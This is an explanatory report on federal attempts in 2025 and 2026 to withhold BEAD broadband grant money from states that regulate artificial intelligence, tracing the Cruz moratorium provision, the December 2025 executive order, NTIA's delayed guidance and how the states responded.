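# Claims that BEAD broadband funds can be withheld from states with AI laws

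## How BEAD works and which money is in question

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion federal grant program for bringing high-speed internet to American homes and businesses that lack it. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. The grants go to the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four smaller territories, and the statute treats all 56 as states.

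In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and President Trump each tried to use this money as leverage against state laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Cruz's budget provision linked BEAD money to a pause in enforcing such laws, and the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1. Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money. The order's main steps have run late. When Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) appeared on September 29, 2026, the policy notice that would impose the restriction was more than six months overdue, and the order had produced no AI condition for a state to violate.

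Whether NTIA could lawfully impose such a condition depends largely on how the program distributes money to the states.

### How the money reaches a state

The rules are in section 1702 of title 47, the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*. They begin with a formula that leaves NTIA little say over how much each state gets. Every state starts with $100 million, except that the four smaller territories share one such amount. A further 10 percent of the appropriation, $4.245 billion, follows each state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas. Whatever remains, roughly $33 billion before administrative costs, follows each state's share of all unserved locations. For most states, then:

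allocation = $100 million + (share of unserved high-cost locations × $4.245 billion) + (share of all unserved locations × the remainder)

An unserved location is one without reliable broadband service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. NTIA has some discretion over which areas count as high-cost. The formula does not depend on what laws a state has passed.

A state cannot draw on its allocation until NTIA approves its plans. The state first files a letter of intent, which can release up to $5 million for planning, then an initial proposal, then a final one. For each proposal, NTIA must decide whether the planned use of funds fits the statute's list of permitted uses, is "in the public interest", and "effectuates the purposes" of the law. Approval of the initial proposal releases at least 20 percent of the allocation, and approval of the final proposal releases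 the rest. If NTIA rejects a proposal, it must notify the state and let it resubmit. The December 2025 order cites these approval rules and the list of permitted uses as its legal basis, according to *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026), a critique of the order by a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Obligation is a separate step from these approvals, in which the government legally commits grant money to a recipient. In an undated announcement, NTIA reported that the government had obligated all $42.45 billion to the states. Obligated money stays out of a state's account until the state draws on it, subject to the terms of its award. But the government can't spend that money elsewhere unless it first cancels the commitment, which is called deobligation.

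The statute gives NTIA two express grounds for doing so. One is a breach of the state's duties in handing out the money, such as the duty to choose capable recipients and to distribute it without discrimination. The other is poor performance, or wasteful or fraudulent spending, as NTIA has defined these in advance. Neither ground refers to a state's laws on other subjects, but the list is not exhaustive, because the same subsection preserves NTIA's "other authority under applicable law".

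Once a state has its money, it awards subgrants through a competition to internet providers and other contractors, called subgrantees. A subgrantee that builds a network generally has four years to start offering service. Outside high-cost areas, the state or the subgrantee must normally cover at least a quarter of project costs from non-federal sources.

Congress also specified what happens to money that a state does not obtain or use. If a state misses an application deadline or fails to win approval in time, its local governments may apply in its place. If none succeeds, NTIA "shall reallocate" the money to other states under the formula for unserved locations. The same rule applies if a state has an approved plan but does not use its full allocation by the deadline.

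### What the money may buy

Subsection (f) of the statute allows states to award subgrants for six purposes:

1. broadband projects in unserved and underserved areas (an underserved location has basic service, but nothing reliable at 100 megabits per second down and 20 up);
2. connections for community anchor institutions, such as schools, libraries and clinics, that lack gigabit service;
3. data collection, broadband mapping and planning;
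4. internet and Wi-Fi equipment, or reduced-cost broadband, in apartment buildings, with priority for poorer ones and those with many unserved households;
5. broadband adoption, including programs that provide affordable devices;
6. "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

The last item is a catch-all, and NTIA decides what it covers. Roll Call reports that the agency has shown interest in ideas including upgraded 911 systems, faster permitting and screen time in classrooms, so the category could extend some way beyond laying cable. "Non-deployment funds" is the program's working label for money left after a state has paid for its approved broadband construction. The phrase does not appear in the statute, but the December 2025 order uses it for the money it would deny to states.

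### Where the $21 billion came from

Under the original rules, this leftover pool would have been much smaller, because NTIA's 2022 funding notice gave priority to projects that used fiber-optic cable from end to end. Fiber is fast and durable but expensive in remote places. By the spring of 2025, three states, Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, had final approval for plans made under those rules.

On June 6, 2025, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) voided all three approvals. Every state, however far along, had to withdraw its preliminary subgrantee choices, run at least one more competition, which NTIA called the "Benefit of the Bargain" round, and submit a final proposal within 90 days. NTIA said it rescinded the approvals because the old plans no longer served the program's goals or the agency's priorities, and it cited a general federal grants regulation that is part of every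 BEAD award. The agency also dropped the requirements on labor practices, climate resilience and net neutrality that the Biden administration had added.

Price decided most of the new round. Satellite and fixed wireless providers could now compete with fiber for priority status if their networks met the statute's technical standards. Among competing bids, a state had to pick the combination with the lowest total cost to BEAD. It could consider other qualities, such as network speed or an earlier completion date, only when a bid's cost per location was within 15 percent of the cheapest bid's. NTIA justified this partly by arguing that some of the earlier plans were extravagant. Nevada's, for example, had included 24 project areas that cost $100,000 or more for each home or business. The savings meant that some rural areas would get a different kind of connection from the fiber they had expected.

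*GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule*, a December 2025 alert for investors from the law firm Cooley, includes figures for Louisiana and Delaware. Louisiana had planned to spend its full allocation of about $1.36 billion. After the new round, it needed $498 million to reach roughly 124,000 locations, which left more than $860 million. Delaware needed only $13.4 million for construction, out of an allocation of just over $100 million.

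The June notice also withdrew approval for all non-deployment activities in states' initial proposals, with new guidance to follow later. States therefore had far more money left over than they had expected and no approved way to spend it.

Nationally, NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) put the estimated savings at $21 billion in February, and Fierce Network was still reporting about that figure in September, after NTIA had approved all 56 final proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the approved construction was set to cost about $18.2 billion. The two figures total $39.2 billion, about $3 billion less than Congress appropriated. The statute's allowances for planning and administration could account for at most about $2 billion of the difference.

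"Savings" is also slightly misleading because it suggests that the money has gone back to taxpayers. Nine days before the December order, NTIA head Arielle Roth was still "operating under the assumption" that states would get to use the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). Some members of Congress later worried that the Commerce Department would return the money to the Treasury. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick committed to spending it according to the statute.

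Cooley describes this money as part of each state's own allocation, whereas McGrail describes it as a consolidated pool of "remaining funds" outside the formula. Cooley's description fits the statute better. The statute provides for money that a state uses, money that NTIA reallocates by formula and money that NTIA deobligates for cause, but it does not mention a national reserve that NTIA may distribute on its own terms.

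In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded that the June notice was a rule, which NTIA should have submitted to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it could take effect. The Congressional Record reprints the opinion in *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter* (2025). The opinion concerned procedure and did not itself cancel any award. Cooley expected the restructuring to survive.

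The pool is likely to shrink before any state spends it on other things. On September 3, 2026, NTIA announced a second building round for unserved locations that the first had missed. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that up to 1 million locations could qualify, at a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion for everything else. An NTIA slide deck obtained by Broadband Breakfast had a tentative count of about 477,000 locations. The new round could take about nine months, and NTIA has indicated that it will not issue guidance on other uses until it has a better idea of the cost.

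### Grant conditions, preemption and executive orders

The threat to BEAD money concerns a grant condition, though public accounts of the AI dispute often describe it as "preemption". A grant condition is something a state must do, or refrain from doing, to receive the money. A state that dislikes the condition can decline the grant and keep its laws. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law whether or not the state takes any federal money.

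BEAD already has conditions of this kind. Under NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), a state that accepts a BEAD award agrees not to use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property, in connection with the grant to advance private parties' economic interests. If the state breaks that promise, the federal government can refuse to cover the costs or terminate the award. The state's eminent domain law remains in force, and the state can still use it for a highway unrelated to BEAD. By contrast, if Congress passed a statute forbidding every state to take property for private benefit, that would be preemption, and it would bind even states that had never accepted broadband money.

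An AI condition would work in the first way. Colorado, whose AI law the December order singles out, had planned to spend roughly $406 million of BEAD money on projects other than networks, according to Cooley. Under such a condition, Colorado could keep and enforce its AI law but would lose access to that money. Unlike the eminent domain term, which governs only what a state does in connection with the grant, the AI condition would depend on laws that a state applies to companies with no part in the broadband program.

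Whether a grant condition amounts to preemption can be disputed. In November 2026 California's utility regulator accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding, although advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse it because they feared the grant terms would preempt state regulations. Neenan (2026) reports in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the regulator wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law, but the administration gave the letter little weight.

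An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It is not itself a grant condition, and it does not ordinarily preempt state law. It can direct an agency to draft grant terms, propose a regulation or bring a lawsuit, if the agency already has the legal power to do so. It cannot repeal or suspend a state law, and it has force against one only to the extent that an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers support it. An order can still affect states through grant terms. For example, NTIA based the eminent domain term on a 2006 executive order, but a state is bound by that term because it is in the state's award.

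The December order depends on the same route. Its BEAD provision calls for a policy notice that makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as quoted by McGrail. The order therefore can't give NTIA more power over the money than Congress has already given it. Congress has much more room because, within constitutional limits, it can preempt state AI laws outright or add a new condition to the BEAD statute, as Cruz's provision would have done.

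## The 2025 Senate provision: $500 million or $42 billion at risk?

Cruz's provision began as a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending package. The moratorium applied to every state and was not tied to broadband grants. The text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its technology with AI, but the moratorium did not depend on where that money went.

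The Senate could not easily pass a ban in that form. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of finding the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that do not affect the budget or whose effect on it is merely incidental to another policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions comply.

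A ban on state laws spends no federal money. A promise that a state makes in return for a grant is more likely to survive the Byrd Rule, because it can count as a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Arnold and Bullock (2025) applied that test in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. Cruz therefore replaced the House's ban with a funding condition, as The Texas Tribune reported, and attached it to BEAD.

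### The June 5 text

Cruz released his first version on June 5, 2025. The Transparency Coalition, or TCAI, reproduced it in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). It added $500 million to BEAD, made AI infrastructure a permitted use of the program's money, and inserted three clauses about state AI laws into the BEAD statute:

- Subsection (q) contained the moratorium. For ten years, "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law regulating AI, with some exceptions.
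- Subsection (p) barred NTIA from obligating "amounts made available to carry out this section" to a state that was not complying with (q).
- An addition to subsection (g) let NTIA deobligate money it had already awarded to a state "not in compliance with subsection (q)".

Accounts of this version disagreed about what states could lose. Axios (2025) and Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that states with AI laws would lose access to the new $500 million. A day later, Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that NTIA could claw back the original $42.45 billion. In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the moratorium was not a funding condition at all.

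The $500 million reading has some basis in subsection (p), which governed only obligations made after the bill became law. NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so the new appropriation was the only money left to obligate. But the deobligation clause covered awards NTIA had already made, with no exception for the original grants, so Broadband Breakfast was right that the older money was at risk.

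The think tank's reading fits the words of subsection (q) best. An "eligible entity" under the BEAD statute is a state, and (q) was not limited to states that accepted money. Every state would therefore have had to stop enforcing its AI laws, even if it turned down the grant, which amounts to preemption. The committee's own materials, however, presented the moratorium as a condition on BEAD funding, and the Center for American Progress acknowledged that a court might read it more narrowly.

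### The June 25 text

MacDonough cleared a revised version on June 21, and Cruz published the new text on June 25. The text set aside $25 million of the new money for NTIA to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure, called master services agreements. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision survive.

The moratorium was now called a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. The more important change was in subsection (q), which now applied only if NTIA obligated "amounts made available under this section" to a state after the bill became law. The Center for American Progress quotes the new wording in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). A state that received no new obligation would no longer be subject to the pause, but this left open whether NTIA could use the original BEAD money to bring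 a state under it.

Cruz said the provision could not put the existing $42 billion at risk. His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, stated that the pause would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported his office's explanation that the conditions applied to money NTIA had yet to obligate. Because "all BEAD funds have been obligated", the office reasoned, the conditions could apply only to the new appropriation. His office also said that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, had confirmed this.

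Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the committee, replied that the provision held all $42 billion "hostage". Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, started from the phrase "this section", which in an amendment to the BEAD statute means the whole statute, not just the paragraph with the new $500 million. She then argued that three other parts of the text extended the pause to the existing money: a duty to certify compliance, a bar on obligating money to subgrantees and the new power to deobligate funds.

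Her suspicions grew when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted the same day that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional $500 million program could hardly do. The post is evidence of what Lutnick wanted from the bill, but it does not settle what the text would have allowed.

### Cantwell's Utah example

Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used Utah to show how the clauses might work together. NTIA had obligated $317 million to Utah, which already had a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI. In her example, Utah does not want any of the new $500 million and intends to keep enforcing its law.

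She began with the requirement that each state certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, even if it declined the new money. Cruz answered that a state that declined the money "does not have to adhere to any of these conditions". The wording of (q) supports him here. NTIA had obligated Utah's money before enactment, so the pause did not apply to Utah, and the state could truthfully certify that it was not violating it. But NTIA might disagree, and the Center for American Progress warned that the agency could reject the certification and leave Utah with little recourse except a lawsuit.

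Cantwell and Cruz's office also disagreed about money that states had not yet committed to internet providers. The revised subsection (p) covered amounts "obligated for expenditures of" a state "or any other subgrantee". Utah had not yet committed any of its $317 million to a provider, so Cantwell argued that the whole sum would be frozen. Cruz's office maintained that the obligations had already happened. The clause did not specify whose obligations counted, but the word "subgrantee" favors Cantwell, because states, not NTIA, award subgrants. However, (p) froze money only for those who did not comply with the pause or with a purchasing rule about the bulk contracts. The pause depended on a new obligation to the state itself, and a payment from Utah to a provider is not one. This part of Cantwell's argument therefore needed a generous reading of both clauses.

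Her third point was that NTIA could deobligate Utah's $317 million for non-compliance. Cruz's office said that NTIA could take back BEAD money only from states that had accepted the extra funding. Bullock and Arnold (2025) partly agreed with both in *The AI Moratorium*. They wrote that the deobligation clause "clearly and unambiguously" applied to all $42.45 billion, but that a state first had to violate the pause, which covered only states that accepted new obligations. On that reading, Utah's $317 million was safe if the state declined the new money, but Utah could lose all of it if it accepted even a small share and later violated the pause.

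The last steps were the hardest for Cruz to answer, and his one-page summary did not address what would happen to money that NTIA took back. If NTIA cancelled Utah's award and then offered the money again, the second offer would be a new obligation made after enactment, so the pause would apply to it. If Utah refused, NTIA could give the $317 million only to states that agreed not to enforce their AI laws. Cantwell assumed that NTIA would cancel the award under its new deobligation power, but Bullock and Arnold pointed out that existing grounds, such as poor performance or wasteful spending, would be enough.

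This route did not require a strained reading of the text, but NTIA would have needed a lawful reason to cancel the first award. States had some cause to worry, because the agency had reopened every state's plan less than three weeks earlier. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), both from the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that Commerce was also prompting states to request amendments to their award agreements. They thought it at least conceivable that much of the original money could be obligated a second time.

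The June 25 text supports Cruz on the immediate effect for a state that declined the new money, but Cantwell on the risk, because NTIA had a plausible way to apply the pause to the old money. CBO's view could not remove that risk because a cost estimate does not bind the agency that runs the program.

### The rewrite and the Cruz–Blackburn compromise

MacDonough also had doubts. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25, and the next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. A source told Axios that the problem was uncertainty over which funds the condition covered (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025).

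The Senate parliamentarian issued her second ruling on June 27. According to a Senate Democratic release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), the provision complied with the Byrd rule if its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million". Cruz welcomed the ruling and said, "The issue is settled."

Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, observed in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that a drafter who wanted to condition only the new $500 million could have referred directly to the subsection that appropriated it. The rewritten bill took much the same approach. The Center for American Progress, one of the harshest critics of the June 25 text, said the new draft addressed nearly all of the problems it had found concerning the $42 billion.

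Over the following weekend, Cruz negotiated another amendment with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican opponent of the moratorium. Her office published the text as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. The amendment cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that received "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", which is the new $500 million. The certification duty and the new deobligation power also applied to a state only "if obligated any funds" from that appropriation.

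With these changes, Cantwell's Utah example no longer applied. If NTIA cancelled Utah's original award and then offered the money again, the second obligation would not come from the new appropriation, so the pause would not apply to it. Bullock (2025) later concluded in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the final drafts put BEAD money at risk only for states that chose to accept part of the $500 million.

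Those states, however, also risked losing older BEAD money, because the deobligation clause still referred to "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity", with no limit on when NTIA had awarded them. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that, according to Cruz's office, states could have BEAD funding rescinded only if they took the extra money. That statement does not rule out the loss of older funds by states that took it. Arnold and Bullock published their Byrd rule memo on June 30 because they thought the latest draft still put the older money at risk. Arguably this was still an issue, since MacDonough had allowed conditions only on the new $500 million.

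This would have been a bad deal for many states. If NTIA had divided the $475 million left after the set-aside in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would have received about $3.5 million. Accepting that money would have put Utah's original $317 million at risk if the state later enforced an AI law covered by the pause.

A state that accepted the money might also have faced lawsuits. Arnold and Bullock argued that the words "may enforce" in subsection (q) created a direct prohibition, which AI companies could probably ask a court to apply even if NTIA did nothing. Courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act that way. The pause could therefore have worked much like preemption for such a state.

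Cantwell then changed her argument, claiming in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that Lutnick could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that she was "still wrong". The amendment did not require any state to accept the $500 million. But it added the money to BEAD without creating a separate application process or an express right to refuse, so her claim depended on how the department would use its existing power over state plans. This made it weaker than her earlier claim, which relied on the wording of the provision.

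The compromise also exempted generally applicable state laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". This condition became the main objection to the deal. Cantwell argued that technology companies would call any serious child safety law an undue burden, and that a law written specifically for chatbots or recommendation algorithms might not count as generally applicable. Among supporters, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the longer list of exemptions made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

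### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn withdrew her support on the night of Monday, June 30, saying in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*, 2025). She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the provision from the bill.

The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, and Cruz voted to strike his own text. The Senate never voted on the five-year compromise, so it struck the ten-year version. *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives its purpose as "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence", so it also removed the new $500 million. The Senate passed the rest of the package later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie.

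The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how little support the moratorium had, though people often cite it as one, because the deal had already collapsed when the vote took place. Cruz had suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Axios reported that Blackburn asked for a roll call. Senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to go on record for a provision that its sponsor had given up. Bernie Moreno of Ohio, for example, had argued in June that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states", but he voted to strike the provision.

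The senators who opposed the provision had different reasons. Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to regulate AI. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal protections for children and privacy, not to preemption itself. Outside the Senate, Cochrane and Fitzhenry thought the funding condition would hurt the wrong states. They argued that California, with an annual budget of about $327 billion, could afford to give up its $1.9 billion BEAD award, while smaller and more rural states needed the money.

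Before the compromise, the vote looked much closer. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republicans would have had to join them. The Texas Tribune had named four senators, Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, as the provision's most ardent Republican opponents, so the deal with Blackburn might have been enough to save it. Cruz said on the Senate floor that the compromise would have passed "easily" if she had not backed out.

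## The December 2025 order: what it directs and what has happened since

Trump signed the December 2025 order just over five months after the Senate struck Cruz's provision. A draft had leaked in November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025), the final version used milder language but kept the restriction on BEAD money.

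### What the text requires

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the Commerce Department two tasks related to BEAD, both of which were due within 90 days, by March 11, 2026.

Section 4 requires the department to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones that conflict with the order's policy. That policy, a single sentence in section 2, calls for American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order does not define "onerous", but the department must at least list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The only state law the order describes is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which appears in the statement of purpose.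 Colorado's law is an obvious candidate for the list, but the order does not itself put it there.

Section 5(a) directs NTIA to issue a policy notice on the BEAD money left over from the 2025 restructuring. The notice must make states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows. It must also describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI rules threatens BEAD construction and the goal of universal service, a conclusion the order prescribes before NTIA has studied the link between AI laws and broadband.

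Section 5(a) applies only to laws that Commerce has identified under section 4, so no state is ineligible without a list of those laws.

Section 5(b) directs agencies across the government only to determine whether they may attach AI conditions to other discretionary grants. A state without a conflicting law might have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already has one could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money. Section 5(a) has no such option. It refers to states "with" onerous laws, so a state could apparently lose its non-deployment funds over a law it had stopped enforcing.

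The order exempts child safety laws only in section 8(b), which limits what two White House advisers may propose to Congress. Their legislative recommendation must not call for preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Sections 4 and 5 have no such exemption, so Commerce could list a state law on children's use of chatbots, and NTIA could then deny the state money because of it. The White House has said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The order's text does not bind Commerce to that assurance.

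Many headlines in December 2025 nevertheless said that Trump had "blocked" states from passing AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) called this a failure of basic civics, and the order's text supports the criticism. Section 8 calls for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the order had already preempted them. Section 3 creates a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, where the government would still have to persuade a judge.

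### How much money the order exposes

The order puts at most about $21 billion of BEAD's $42.45 billion at risk, because its restriction covers only non-deployment funds, not money for approved construction. States with AI laws have been able to take their construction money. California, which in 2025 passed a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, was the last state to accept BEAD funding, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026).

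The sum at risk is also shrinking, because part of it will go to NTIA's second round of network building. Section 5(a) lets NTIA set conditions on all "remaining funding", but it requires the agency to exclude states with listed laws only from "non-deployment funds". Money for new networks is deployment money, so the mandatory exclusion does not cover it. NTIA might still try to attach an AI condition to the new round, but neither Roll Call nor Broadband Breakfast described one in its report on the September notice.

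The round's total cost is uncertain. NTIA plans to cap each state's share based on the state's number of eligible locations and the average cost per location in its approved plan. On that basis, researchers at Santorelli's institute estimate that the round would cost about $5.3 billion if it covers the same kinds of locations as the first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. That would leave about $15.7 billion.

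NTIA's own tentative count of 477,000 locations points to a smaller bill. The approved plans cover about 3.79 million locations for $18.2 billion, or roughly $4,800 each:

477,000 locations × $4,800 ≈ $2.3 billion

This would leave about $18.7 billion, a rough figure because costs differ widely between states and the caps apply state by state. Together with Santorelli's earlier, higher estimates, it suggests that between $12 billion and $19 billion will remain exposed.

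Other changes could raise or lower the total. Broadband Breakfast reports that Minnesota's broadband office has asked NTIA to let it spend some of the remaining money on existing projects, because component prices have risen since providers bid. After updates to the federal coverage maps, NTIA has also asked states to remove hundreds of thousands of satellite locations from their awards, which could lower the cost of the first round.

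### The missed deadlines

NTIA had planned to release two documents in March 2026: general guidance on how states could use non-deployment funds, and the policy notice on AI laws. Since then, officials have repeatedly set new dates for the guidance:

- On March 6, NTIA announced that it was "taking additional time" to review comments on possible uses of the money. March 11 then passed without the guidance or the AI notice.
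- In April, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that he expected a plan for the funds "over the next two months", Roll Call reports.
- On June 30, Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer". On the AI notice, she said that "no final decision" had been made, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).
- On September 3, NTIA issued a supplemental notice for the new building round. It left all other uses to "subsequent guidance" and gave no date, as Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) describes.
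- In late September, six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, wrote to urge NTIA to release the guidance. They called the building round "a worthy goal" but wanted the other work to proceed in parallel.

NTIA disputes that it missed the summer deadline. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the building round was the guidance Roth had promised. That is hard to reconcile with her testimony, because lawmakers had asked about the delayed guidance on non-deployment funds, and the September notice postponed that subject.

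Roth revealed little about the AI notice. She told Representative Doris Matsui of California that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship", that she would not prejudge the review, and that the result would "comply with the law". Matsui, who is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

Roll Call's report of September 29, 2026, is the most recent to confirm explicitly that NTIA had not released the AI notice. Later news about the remaining money has concerned the building round. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that by November 12, states had received lists of tentatively eligible locations and had about three months to handle challenges to them. The September notice allows up to 90 days after that for bidding and another 90 for NTIA's review. If everyone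 uses the full time, the round will end around August 2027. Guidance on other uses could come earlier, perhaps when the bids are in and the cost is clearer.

Sources conflict on whether Commerce has published Section 4's list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that Commerce published it on March 11, 2026, and that it named four laws: Colorado's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, and two California laws, one on advanced AI models and the other on training data. But on April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation.

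Axios is a much better source on this point. It checked which parts of the order the agencies had carried out and asked Commerce for comment, but the department did not respond. The wiki's date is the order's deadline, and the findings it attributes to Commerce closely follow the order's own complaints about altered outputs, compelled disclosure and a patchwork of state rules. The entry may have begun as a prediction of what the list would contain. Axios' report does not rule out a list published after April, but the funding restriction would still need a policy notice, and that was missing five months later.

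In March, the administration released the legislative recommendation required by the order, a four-page framework. But the missing list also delays section 6 of the order, which directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's 90-day period for starting that work begins only when Commerce publishes the list.

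### Whether any state has lost money

ABC News reported on June 14, 2026, that the White House had given no indication that it had withheld money from a state over an AI law. The later delays make it unlikely that any state has since been denied non-deployment funds for that reason. NTIA has not yet told any state how it may spend those funds, so it has had no occasion to pay some states and refuse others.

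The delay still affects states, which cannot yet use this money for purposes such as broadband adoption programs. A state with no AI laws has to wait just as long as Colorado or California, so a state can't attribute its wait to its own AI laws. NTIA attributes the delay to the comments it had to review and the unknown cost of the building round. The unresolved AI notice may have slowed the general guidance, since NTIA once expected to release the two together.

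### How states have responded

The threat does not seem to have stopped state legislatures. By June 2026 they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit. An Illinois bill goes further than the laws California and New York passed in 2025. It requires developers of large AI models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own policies. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that people in Illinois are "pretty independent." The bill passed almost unanimously and was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk in June.

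The number of bills is weak evidence about whether the order deterred lawmakers, however, because there might have been more without it. State lawmakers have also moved from broad measures, such as holding developers accountable for bias, to narrower ones that address specific concerns, such as chatbots that talk to children. ABC News connects this change to earlier vetoes and resistance from governors, not to the threat to withhold broadband money.

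Axios reported in April that the White House was also intervening directly in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, an effort Axios described as "whack-a-mole". A call from the White House could change a bill without any list or policy notice, so those states are under more pressure than the order's missed deadlines suggest.

### The conditions NTIA has imposed on other state laws

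NTIA has used BEAD money against state laws that regulate broadband, not AI. In October 2025, Roth announced that states taking BEAD money would have to exempt participating internet providers from price regulation and net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all internet traffic equally. The administration argued that net neutrality is a form of rate regulation, which it says the BEAD statute does not allow (Brodkin, 2025, *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws*). California lawmakers had already dropped a bill to require $15 broadband plans because of the risk to the state's BEAD funding.

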